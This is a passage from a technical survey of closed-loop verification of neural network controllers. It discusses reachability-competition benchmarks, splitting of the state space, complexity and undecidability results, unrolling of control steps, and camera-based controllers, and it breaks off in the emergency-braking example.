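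CartPole combines several of these causes. It runs for 10 seconds, or 500 control steps of 0.02 seconds each. The cart's position and the pole's angle each start between −0.1 and 0.1. During the last two seconds, the position, the angle and the pole's angular velocity must each stay between −0.001 and 0.001. The total error must therefore stay below 0.001, even if the true states take up almost none of that range. By the recurrence, the error per step can be at most 0.00001 if L is 0.99, 0.000002 if L is 1 and 0.00000007 if L is 1.01.

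The plant is also unstable. We calculate from the benchmark's equations that a small tilt would grow by about 11 percent in each control step if the control did not respond to it, or by a factor of about 4 × 10²³ over 500 steps. The computed set can stay small only if the analysis captures the controller's correction accurately at every step.

The organisers' explanation, that control steps are frequent, is plausible. But in a shorter step the control acts for less time, so an error in its value moves the plant less. Frequent steps are harmful mainly when each one loses precision by an amount that doesn't shrink with its length, for example through converting or pruning the set. In Moore's example, boxing the set more often raises the growth per revolution from 16 to at most 535.

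CORA's partial proof suggests that the number of steps isn't the whole explanation. CORA finished this proof in 227 seconds with the same controller and number of steps, but with a starting set whose sides were 40 percent as long. If the bounds grew by a fixed factor per step and all errors were proportional to the size of the set, the final set would be only 2.5 times narrower. That would be enough if the full set's bounds had narrowly missed the target, but not if they had become extremely wide. So either the full set narrowly missed, or some errors grew faster than its width. Faster growth seems likely, because the plant's equations contain the sine and cosine of the angle and multiply the control by the cosine. A wider set can also make more of the controller's neurons unstable.

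### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds, with one control step per second. The plant is linear, so there is no linearisation error. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set exploded and the result was "unknown".

The organisers blame the safety condition, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target in metres. This is demanding because the margin can be as small as about 0.007 metres per second. At the closest starting position, 70 metres away in each direction, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. The limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer, so if it started there, headed inwards at that speed and never used its thrusters, it would break the limit after about 11 seconds.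 A proof therefore has to show that the controller brakes in time, and an error of about 0.06 newtons in each control force during the first second could use up the margin.

JuliaReach's partial proof fits this explanation, because halving the range of starting velocities raises the smallest starting margin about 28 times, from 0.007 to 0.205.

But CORA's reachable set depends only on the starting set, the controller and the plant, so the safety condition can't explain why the set exploded. The set would be just as large if the condition were linear. A strict condition can, however, turn an existing small overestimate into an "unknown" result.

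The plant is also an unlikely cause. It rotates its states so slowly that, without any control, continuously enclosing them in boxes would widen the range of velocities by only about a tenth over the 40 seconds. The growth therefore most likely comes from the controller and its interaction with the plant. The controller is large for this suite, with 512 tanh neurons, and its input positions vary by 36 metres in each direction. Every neuron whose input varies adds some error. If the analysis loses part of the link between velocity and braking, the computed set can include spacecraft that accelerate when they should slow down.

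This argument is by elimination, and it could be tested by running CORA on the same plant with a much smaller controller trained for the same task. If the set no longer exploded, that would suggest that network size does limit closed-loop verification for docking. For CartPole, the unstable plant and the strict target are probably more important.

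## Splitting the state space, and what complexity theory adds

Most errors in a closed-loop analysis grow with the size of the set the tool tracks. Tools therefore often split the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. If every piece is safe, so is the whole set. Splitting can make a failed proof succeed, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the tool must analyse the network for every piece at every control step.

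### Why smaller pieces give tighter bounds

Splitting works best against errors that grow faster than the set. In the earlier example with w(k+1) = 0.9w(k) + w(k)², a starting radius of 0.11 grows to about 1,300 after 30 steps. If we cut the starting set in half, each piece has a radius of 0.055, which shrinks to about 0.005 after 30 steps. Halving the radius divides the linearisation error by four, and each piece may also have fewer unstable neurons.

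Splitting helps much less when the loss is proportional to the width. Take the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) again, with the controller u = −1.5x. A tool that bounds the control separately from the state multiplies the width of each piece by 3.5 at every step, however narrow the piece is. To keep every piece no wider than the starting set for ten steps, the tool would have to cut that set into about 276,000 pieces.

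It can do far better by splitting the set again after every step. Suppose it divides the range from −1 to 1 into ten fixed cells of width 0.2. In the cell from 0.8 to 1, the term 2x lies between 1.6 and 2 and the control lies between −1.5 and −1.2, so the next state lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The same calculation for the other nine cells also gives next states between −0.8 and 0.8. The computed set therefore stays within the original range for any number of steps. Small cells partly restore the link between state and control, because each range of control values belongs to a narrow range of states.

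### The cost of extra dimensions

If a tool cuts the range of each of n state variables into m parts, it gets mⁿ pieces.

| Parts per variable | 2 variables | 4 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Reducing the linearisation error by a factor of 100 requires pieces a tenth as wide. That takes 100 pieces for a system with two variables and a trillion for a system with 12, if all of them vary.

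An image can have thousands of input dimensions, but this causes little trouble because the region being verified is usually tiny and the verifier can split neurons instead of inputs. If each pixel in a 784-pixel image can rise or fall by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the region makes up about 10⁻¹³³² of all possible images. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that robustness verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs but analyse only tiny fractions of the input space. Their own tool covers the full input space, but had handled at most 270 ReLUs.

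Splitting neurons is less useful in a closed loop. The network runs again at every control step, so 20 unstable neurons per step would mean 1,000 neurons to split over 50 steps. Splitting them all would remove the errors from the ReLUs but not those from a nonlinear plant. Dividing the starting set into smaller sets reduces both kinds of error.

### Splitting in the 2026 competition

The table shows how the tools split the starting sets in several successful proofs that Sasaki and colleagues report. Each factor is the number of parts into which a tool cut one variable's range.

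| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 | 3,466 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 = 640 | 135 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 = 25 | 22 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 | 67 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 | 825 s |
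| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 | 66 s |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 3 × 7 = 21 | 7 s |

Tools save a lot of work by not splitting every variable. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split each of the three position ranges into eight parts, split one velocity range in half and left the other two unsplit. Splitting all six ranges into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces.

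Better set representations can also reduce the need to split. CORA proved the quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds, about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the same hardware. CORA's polynomial zonotopes keep curved relations between the state and the control, while CROWN-Reach bounds the controller with straight lines and needs pieces small enough for those lines to fit well. This is probably the main reason CORA was faster, although the two tools also analyse the plant differently.

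JuliaReach's quadrotor proof covered only a trillionth of the full starting set, so covering all of it would take a trillion pieces of that size. At 10 seconds per piece, the proof would take about 300,000 years on one machine. Somewhat larger pieces might also have worked, but even if each were ten times as wide in all six varying dimensions, the proof would need a million pieces and take about four months.

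Splitting also multiplies the time needed to analyse a large controller. With 1,024 pieces and 50 control steps, CROWN-Reach had to analyse the quadrotor's network at least 51,200 times. If each analysis took a minute, as CROWN's originally did for a network with over 10,000 neurons, this would take 36 days. Graphics processors make this much faster, but a closed-loop tool still can't spend as long on each pass through the network as an open-loop tool can.

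### Training controllers to need fewer pieces

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot starts in a square 0.2 units wide and must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The developers trained the first with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. They trained the second to be robust by representing the uncertainty about each state as a set and updating the weights using the whole set.

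CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting recursively, which took 412 seconds. The robust one took it 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach verified the robust controller in 8 seconds but could not verify the standard one.

The plant, the starting set and the size of the network are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training. A controller trained on sets probably responds more gradually to changes in the state, which would reduce both the errors in its bounds and their growth from step to step. Certified training has a similar effect on image classifiers but reduces their performance, and training on sets may do the same to controllers. The benchmark compares only one pair of controllers, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

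A robust controller can also be unsafe. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller violates its specification. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved that the "less robust" controller meets its specification, but that specification allows wider ranges.

### Branching from discrete choices

A tool may also have to follow several cases because the system itself contains choices. VerticalCAS, the competition's vertical collision avoidance benchmark, issues one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The previous advisory determines which network chooses the next one. If the reachable set includes states that lead to different advisories, the tool has to follow each advisory separately.

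The pilot's response adds more branches, because most advisories let the pilot choose from three accelerations. For instance, "do not climb" permits a downward acceleration of g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is gravitational acceleration. Three choices at each of ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. This is an upper limit, because the four strongest advisories permit only one acceleration, and a pilot who already complies with a repeated advisory doesn't accelerate.

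The specification covers every choice the pilot could make, but the organisers let tools assume one fixed rule for those choices instead. Under the "middle" rule, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and under the "worst" rule, the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the aircraft is already descending at one of four speeds.

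| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle rule | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach got the same results under both rules, and JuliaReach matched them under the middle rule, the only one it used. Each run took less than half a second.

A violation under either rule also counts against the full specification, because the pilot is allowed to make those choices. The system therefore fails for the three faster descents. For the slowest descent, the two proofs don't settle whether the system meets the full specification, because the worst rule looks only one step ahead. A choice that seems safer now could lead to a different advisory and bring the aircraft closer later.

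Analyzing the remaining sequences is feasible. CORA took 0.12 seconds for the slowest descent under the worst rule, so running 59,049 such analyses one after another would take about two hours. But 20 steps would give 3.5 billion sequences. A tool could instead treat the acceleration as a range from g/4 to g/3, which covers all three choices at once but makes the bounds looser.

The benchmark counts a violation when vertical separation is 100 feet or less at any step. These violations are not collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the ten steps end.

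### Verifying collision avoidance with cells

The benchmark comes from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, who verified a similar loop over 40 seconds. Their method divides the whole state space into fixed cells, like the ten cells in the example above:

1. For each cell, use an open-loop verifier to find every advisory that the network can give there.
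2. Assume that the network can give any of those advisories from any state in the cell.
3. Use the plant's equations to find every cell that the aircraft can reach in the next second.
4. Repeat this from all the cells reached so far.

This avoids the exponential growth in sequences. If a thousand sequences of pilot choices lead to the same cell, the method continues from that cell only once. It can also cover a continuous range of accelerations. However, each step enlarges the set to whole cells, so the cells have to be small.

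Julian and Kochenderfer split the state space for VerticalCAS into 3.65 million cells and ran 32.8 million Reluplex queries, which took 175 processor-hours. They proved that no near mid-air collision can occur when the intruder flies level and the pilot's accelerations stay within fixed limits. The proof failed when they let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2. It also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, because the network could keep reversing its advice. Limiting the network to one reversal made the delayed system provably safe.

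They also proved that a network with five layers of 30 neurons gets the mountain car up its hill from any starting position and speed. The state has only two variables, but the proof needed 341,523 cells. Whenever a cell appeared among its own possible next cells, the analysis could not rule out that the car stayed in it forever, so they divided that cell further.

In a follow-up paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced Reluplex with another verifier, ReluVal. It answered 52.5 million queries about slightly larger VerticalCAS networks in 5.54 processor-hours, about 50 times faster per query than Reluplex. They also verified HorizontalCAS, a system that gives turn advisories using 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Covering its three continuous state variables (two for relative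 position and one for relative heading) took 74.1 million cells, and ReluVal answered 14.8 billion queries in 227 processor-hours.

The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the possible collision time for VerticalCAS and 115 seconds after it for HorizontalCAS. Every later step would produce the same set, which contained no collisions, so the proofs show that each system stays safe indefinitely under the assumed flight rules.

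Those rules were strict for HorizontalCAS. The aircraft flew at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and the proof failed if turn rates were allowed to vary even slightly. With retrained networks that gave advisories more often, the proof held for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. Allowing a position error of up to 5 percent made ReluVal about 100 times slower, and the proof failed again.

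Covering a range of speeds would add two dimensions. Dividing the aircraft's speed range into 11 parts and the intruder's into 12 would create 132 times as many cells. If the average time per cell stayed the same, the 227 hours would become about 30,000, or more than three years on a single processor. The networks would need two more inputs but could otherwise stay the same size.

### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

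The ACAS Xu networks, which Ladner and colleagues include in the open-loop competition, are larger and take both speeds as inputs. Bak and Tran verified the loop without verifying the networks. They rounded the state to the nearest point on a grid before it reached the network, so the network gives the same advisory everywhere in a grid cell, and running it once is enough to find that advisory. The computation required depends on how long the network takes to run, whatever layers it has, but it still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

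They also work backwards, which avoids examining states that could never lead to a collision:

1. Divide the collision states into cells.
2. Choose a cell and a turn command, and compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. For a fixed command the plant is linear, so this takes one matrix multiplication.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that set, and keep only those for which they give that command.
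4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are out of each other's range. If they are out of range, the search has found a path from a permitted starting state to a collision.

Each cell spanned 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, and the collision states filled 1,267,200 cells. Even cells this coarse were enough to find the collisions described earlier, which also occurred without the rounding.

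Bak and Tran used the same method to prove that the rounded system avoids collisions at the one-second checks for a faster aircraft, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They had to halve the position and speed cells, and the proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system. The proof applies only to a controller that rounds its inputs. They suggest that a real system could include the rounding, which might make its control slightly worse but verification much easier.

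Random testing was much less effective. It found about 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated flights when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only about seven collisions in 100 batches when the altitude difference was changing.

For comparison, they ran the method with the same two fixed speeds as HorizontalCAS. It proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds, using at most about two processor-hours, even though the ACAS Xu networks are larger. Part of the gain comes from the weaker assumptions the cell method allows, such as inexact turns.

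Teuber and colleagues checked a third system, a set of vertical collision avoidance networks with six layers of 45 neurons. They replaced the loop with a condition on a single step, so their results aren't limited to a fixed time span. With an intruder in level flight, the networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" and unsafe for each of the six stronger advisories. In one case, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The complete analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours per previous advisory.

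This doesn't contradict the proofs for VerticalCAS. The networks are different, and so are the starting states. Teuber and colleagues start from every state in which a collision is still provably avoidable, regardless of the previous advisory, while Julian and Kochenderfer start when the intruder first comes into range. Some of the unsafe states may never occur in a flight that begins that way.

### How hard one pass is in theory

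Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size in the worst case. For one pass through a ReLU network, the basic problem is whether some permitted input produces an output in a target set. If the target set consists of the bad outputs, the property holds exactly when no such input exists.

This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for each of them.

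Katz and colleagues first proposed this result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. Katz and colleagues had used an input that violates the property as the certificate, without showing that such an input always has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and off, because fixing these reduces the query to a linear program.

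For the other half, they translated a standard NP-complete problem called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Its output y is the sum of two parts:

- Each input x contributes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½). This is ½ if x is exactly 0 or 1, and less otherwise.
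- Each clause contributes a penalty. For "A or B or not C" it is −max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 0 if the clause is true and −1 if it is false.

With n variables, y can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So y can equal n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The original proof by Katz and colleagues also used a mechanism meant to force the inputs towards 0 or 1, but it accepted other values.

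This network has a single hidden layer and one output, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard when each weight and bias can take only one of three values (0, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number).

The number of inputs matters here because the translation needs one for each variable in the formula, and a controller has only a few. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and 500 such boundaries divide a four-dimensional space into at most 2.6 billion regions. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons and four inputs, so its neurons have at most 2.6 billion combinations of states, compared with 2⁵⁰⁰ if they were independent. Although 2.6 billion is still a lot, NP-hardness gives little reason to expect a small controller to be harder to verify than an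 image classifier.

### Why an unlimited loop is undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that closed-loop reachability is undecidable when the number of control steps is unlimited. Their plant only copies the control values into the next state, so all the difficulty comes from running the network repeatedly.

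In the proof, the loop simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can still run any program. The machine has two counters that hold whole numbers of any size, and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, jump to another line if the counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops.

The state of the loop has three numbers: the current line p and the two counters c₀ and c₁. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. To do this, the network first needs a signal a that equals 1 on a chosen line ℓ and 0 on every other line. One formula with this property is

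a = max(0, p − ℓ + 1) − 2·max(0, p − ℓ) + max(0, p − ℓ − 1)

The network can then carry out each kind of instruction:

- To add 1 to a counter, it computes c₀ + a.
- To subtract 1 without going below zero, it computes max(0, c₀ − a).
- To test for zero, it computes max(0, a − c₀), which is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is zero. It uses this signal to change the next line number.

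The loop starts at (0, 0, 0) and reaches the line number of the "stop" instruction only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches a given set of states could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

This construction uses only six hidden layers, three inputs and three outputs, although the layers get wider for longer programs. The starting set is a single point, so the result does not depend on wide input regions or on loss of precision in computed bounds.

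For some plants, including those that switch between a fixed number of linear rules, Schilling and Zimmermann also give a method that eventually finds every violation. It checks whether the loop can reach a bad state after one step, then after two, and so on. If the system is safe, the search may never end.

### Whether the theory explains the gap

Every benchmark in the competition has a fixed horizon, from 10 to 500 control steps, so the step from NP-complete to undecidable doesn't explain the gap between open-loop and closed-loop verification there. Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about particular systems. Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe for unlimited time because its set of reachable cells happened to stop changing.

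With a fixed horizon and a piecewise-linear plant, verifying the loop is again a one-pass problem. A certificate for a violation can list, for each step, which ReLUs are on and which linear rule the plant follows. Checking it then requires solving a single linear program, as it did for one pass. The problem is therefore still in NP, and the number of ReLUs is about the number of neurons in the controller times the number of steps.

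The cruise controller's 100 hidden neurons become 5,000 over 50 steps, which isn't an unusual size for open-loop verification. Tjeng and colleagues verified an image classifier with almost ten times as many neurons, although very few of them were unstable. Both problems could take exponential time in the worst case, so their complexity class doesn't explain why the closed-loop problem is so much harder in practice.

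This comparison has limits because most of the competition's plants are not piecewise linear. They contain sines, cosines or products of variables, which a linear program can't represent exactly. The docking plant is linear, but its controller uses tanh neurons. VerticalCAS is the only benchmark with both ReLU networks and a piecewise-linear plant, and the tools solve it in a fraction of a second when the pilot follows a fixed rule. Nonlinear plants could therefore account for some of the gap, but the NP-completeness and undecidability results don't measure how much.

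## Unrolling the loop into one large network

Unrolling joins all the control steps into one large network, which tightens the bounds and lets a verifier analyze the steps in a single query. The network's input is the starting state, and its output is the state after the last step. Although verifiers can handle networks with over a hundred million parameters, recent tools join only two to 20 steps at a time, while the competition's quadrotor runs for 50 steps and CartPole for 500.

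### Analysing steps separately or together

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes concrete from symbolic analysis. A concrete analysis computes an explicit set after every control step, such as a range for each state variable, and starts the next step from that set. A symbolic analysis keeps several steps together as equations and computes an explicit set only at the end. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) calls the first approach recursive and the second one-shot. Chen's published code, *NN-System-Reachability*, compares them on discrete-time systems over a fixed number of steps.

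The joint form is tighter because a concrete analysis starts each step from every point in the computed set, including points the system cannot reach. A joint analysis follows only trajectories that begin in the real starting set. The cart from the discussion of wrapping shows how much this can matter. Its controller computes u = −p − v, and the position p and velocity v both start between −1 and 1. We assume the tool describes the controller exactly, so the only loss of precision comes from enclosing the states in a box.

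| Steps joined before each new box | Boxes drawn | Computed position after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | ±23.5 |
| 5 | 10 | ±5.1 |
| 10 | 5 | ±1.29 |
| 25 | 2 | ±0.19 |
| 50 | 1 | ±0.18 |

The last row is the true range. Joining 25 steps is almost as good as joining all 50, so a tool may not have to unroll the whole horizon.

A joint query also gives the verifier a condition to check, which the intermediate sets of a concrete analysis lack. Sidrane and colleagues can check whether any starting state leads to an unsafe state at step k without describing the reachable set. They need one query for each step of the horizon, and the query for step k contains k copies of the controller. For 50 steps, the queries contain 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 copies in total.

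Errors made inside the controller remain when steps are joined. In the earlier example, the plant is x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with u = −1.5x. If CROWN's lines enclose each ReLU with a lower slope of 0, two steps from ±1 give a range of ±4 whether the verifier analyses them separately or together, although the true range is ±0.25. A box adds no error when there is only one state variable, so all the looseness comes from the lines around the ReLUs. To remove it, the verifier has to choose better slopes or split neurons.

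### The size of an unrolled quadrotor

Fifty copies of the quadrotor's controller, with its three hidden layers of 64 neurons, contain 9,600 hidden neurons in 150 hidden layers.

The plant's equations depend on the old state as well as the control value, so a plain layered network must also carry the 12 state variables past the controller's hidden layers. A ReLU that is always on can do this without error, because max(0, x + c) − c equals x whenever x is at least −c. This adds 12 × 3 × 50 = 1,800 neurons, all stable.

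That network is small by open-loop standards. The residual image classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified has about 11 times as many neurons as the 50 controllers combined, but only 1,906 of the classifier's neurons were unstable. The quadrotor's 9,600 sigmoids all add some error, so the verifier must approximate five times as many neurons in the smaller network.

The unrolled network is also deeper, and CROWN works back through every earlier layer to bound each one. Analysing the quadrotor's controller one step at a time takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 layer substitutions per step, or 300 over 50 steps. Joining all 150 layers raises the total to 11,325. A computer can manage that, but the bounds also tend to loosen with depth.

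*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) measured this loosening on image classifiers with polynomial activation functions. Its tool works backwards from a target for the output to certify inputs that are sure to meet it. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it certified 84.5 percent of the inputs that met the target. With four layers the share fell to 74.3 percent, although the network had only 24 percent more parameters and the tool made the same number of splits.

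A wide starting set makes both problems worse because it loosens the approximations of the network, as Everett and colleagues note. In an unrolled network, the second copy of the controller receives the range the verifier computed for the first copy's result. If that range is too wide, the verifier uses looser lines for the neurons in the second copy, and the same happens in each later copy.

The count of 9,600 also leaves out the plant. A network verifier has no layer for the solution of a differential equation, so someone must first replace the plant's motion with a formula for the next state. A proof about that formula covers the original plant only if the formula has a known error bound.

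### Writing the plant as part of the network

An early way around this was to restrict the plant. Julian and Kochenderfer describe a method that writes the network and its surroundings as one large mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program with some yes-or-no variables. It needs plants with linear rules, although a second network can approximate a nonlinear plant. Sidrane and colleagues object that a proof about such an approximation says nothing certain about the original equations. OVERT therefore encloses the equations, in this order:

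1. Break each equation into simple pieces, such as sums and functions of one variable.
2. Turn products into functions of one variable with the identity xy = exp(log x + log y), after shifting x and y so that both are positive.
3. Enclose each nonlinear function between two chains of straight segments.
4. Write the segments, the controller and the steps to be joined as one mixed-integer program.

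More segments make the enclosure tighter but add choices for the solver. For the function x² between −1 and 1, the largest error of the upper chain is 1 with one segment, 1/4 with two and 1/16 with four. In an example with a pendulum, whose equations contain one sine, the two chains around the sine use 16 maximum and minimum operations, each a choice between two linear pieces, like a ReLU. Over 50 steps, this one sine would add 800 choices.

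Even when the steps are joined, loose concrete sets still affect the query, although less directly than before. OVERT needs the range of each variable to place the segments around a function, and it gets that range from a concrete analysis of the previous step. If the range is twice as wide as it should be, the error of a chain around x² with the same number of segments becomes four times as large.

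### Joining a few steps at a time

Each extra step adds about as many constraints as the one before, and the time to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with its size. Sidrane and colleagues therefore use a mixed scheme called hybrid-symbolic. The tool runs fast concrete steps to get the ranges it needs, then goes back and solves a block of steps jointly. The next block starts from the resulting box. One example schedule uses blocks of 5, 10 and 5 steps.

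*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by adding a backward one. For a unicycle that must reach a goal after 50 steps, the tool covers 47 steps forwards, in four blocks of ten and one of seven. It then works three steps back from the goal to find states that are sure to reach it. If these include every state that the forward analysis allows at step 47, the unicycle always reaches the goal. A similar backward analysis from the unsafe states proves that the unicycle avoids them.

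The tests used three of the competition's plants, with newly trained ReLU controllers that had 0.5, 1 and 2 times as many neurons as the competition's own. The attitude benchmark ran for 10 steps and TORA for 20. The FABRIC times in the table are totals for the runs for reaching the goal and avoiding unsafe states, since a full proof needs both.

| Benchmark | Controller size | Forward analysis only | FABRIC |
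|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | half | 2 s | 17 s |
| TORA | same | 2 s | 17 s |
| TORA | double | 3 s | 26 s |
| Unicycle | half | 1,303 s | 573 s |
| Unicycle | same | 1,158 s | 521 s |
| Unicycle | double | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Attitude control | half | 6,980 s | 12,366 s |
| Attitude control | same | 5,823 s | 10,808 s |
| Attitude control | double | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

Working backwards helps on the unicycle but takes longer on the other two. The effect of network size is clearer in the forward times. On attitude control, the largest controller has four times as many neurons as the smallest, yet the analysis took only 3 percent longer. The unicycle's times depend more on the controller, but with the standard controllers, a step of attitude control still took about 25 times as long as a step of the unicycle. Attitude control has six state variables to the unicycle's four, and its equations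 multiply many of them together, so the plant probably explains most of the difference.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* also computes an exact answer, but without building the unrolled network. It stores each starting state together with the state it leads to in a single hybrid zonotope. That set still grows with every unstable ReLU at every step, so the solver has to search the same combinations as in an unrolled network.

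### Merging a linear plant exactly

A linear plant is the easiest case, because a network layer computes linear functions and the plant's equations can be merged into its weights. Albool and Shoukry used this approach for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and six controls, whose controller has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. They replaced the simulator's equations with linear ones along a recorded run and merged these with the controller, which gave two layers per control step. Unrolling 20 steps produced a 40-layer network that covers one second of motion.

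The tool searched small boxes around recorded states, with sides based on the likely errors of the robot's sensors. It certified that the robot would fall from some states and would not fall from others, where a fall means pitching forward by at least one radian.

This is the longest joint analysis among these examples, and it has more state variables than the quadrotor. But the certificates hold only for the linear equations. The robot's dynamics change abruptly when its feet touch or leave the ground, so the linear model can drift from the simulator. Albool and Shoukry therefore replayed sampled states in the simulator as a check, and they do not present the result as a guarantee about the robot. The analysis reached 20 steps by leaving out the plant's nonlinearity and most of the state space, which are two of the main difficulties in the quadrotor benchmark.

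### Controllers that see through a camera

Some of the largest unrolled networks come from controllers that take camera images as input. The verification problem for these controllers is hard even to state, because nobody can write down a formula for every image the camera might see in a given state. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), a network trained to produce realistic images from a given input. The input consists of the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that represent everything else that affects the image, such as the lighting. The cGAN and the controller together form a single network that takes a handful of numbers and outputs a control value.

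Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, start from this method and try to tighten it. The original version works through a grid of cells, much like the collision avoidance proofs of Julian and Kochenderfer. It combines each cell's range of control values with its range of states to get a box of next states, and marks every cell that the box touches. Cai and colleagues separate two sources of looseness:

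- One-step error arises within a control step. The method bounds the control separately from the state, which is the dependency problem, and then encloses the result in a box.
- Multi-step error arises between steps, because the method rounds each box outwards to whole cells before it continues.

To reduce one-step error, they join the plant to the generator and controller in two ways. The first adds the plant's equations as a final layer and uses α,β-CROWN to bound the next state directly. The second uses nnenum to compute the network's exact outputs and the inputs that produce them, then passes these sets through a linear approximation of the plant with a bound on its error. The second method is tighter but only works for ReLU networks of moderate size. To reduce multi-step error, they unroll two or three control steps before rounding to cells.

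### Steering a taxiing aircraft

The first test case is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The state has two variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error, and the controller acts once a second. The generator and controller together have eight fully connected layers. Sydney Katz and colleagues had already reduced the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale to make the analysis feasible.

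Adding the plant as a layer failed here because the plant's equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, which goes to infinity at 90 degrees. The first, loose bounds on the angle went past 90 degrees, so α,β-CROWN returned an infinite range. Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum. The table shows how many cells each method marked as reachable, first from a single cell and then from a wide starting set after the result had stopped changing.

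| Method | From one cell, after two steps | Wide starting set, at the end | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Plant joined, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Plant joined, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final set is 175 percent larger than the one from two unrolled steps. About two thirds of the improvement came from joining the plant to the network, and the rest from unrolling. All three methods showed that the aircraft settles near the centre line, but the difference mattered in harder variants. With cells twice as wide in each direction, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

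### Emergency braking

The second test is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance and the speed, the plant is linear, and the generator has four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01. One version of the system uses convolutional layers. The other has 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. It produces 32 by 32 pixel colour images, which have 24 times as many output values as those in the taxiing system.

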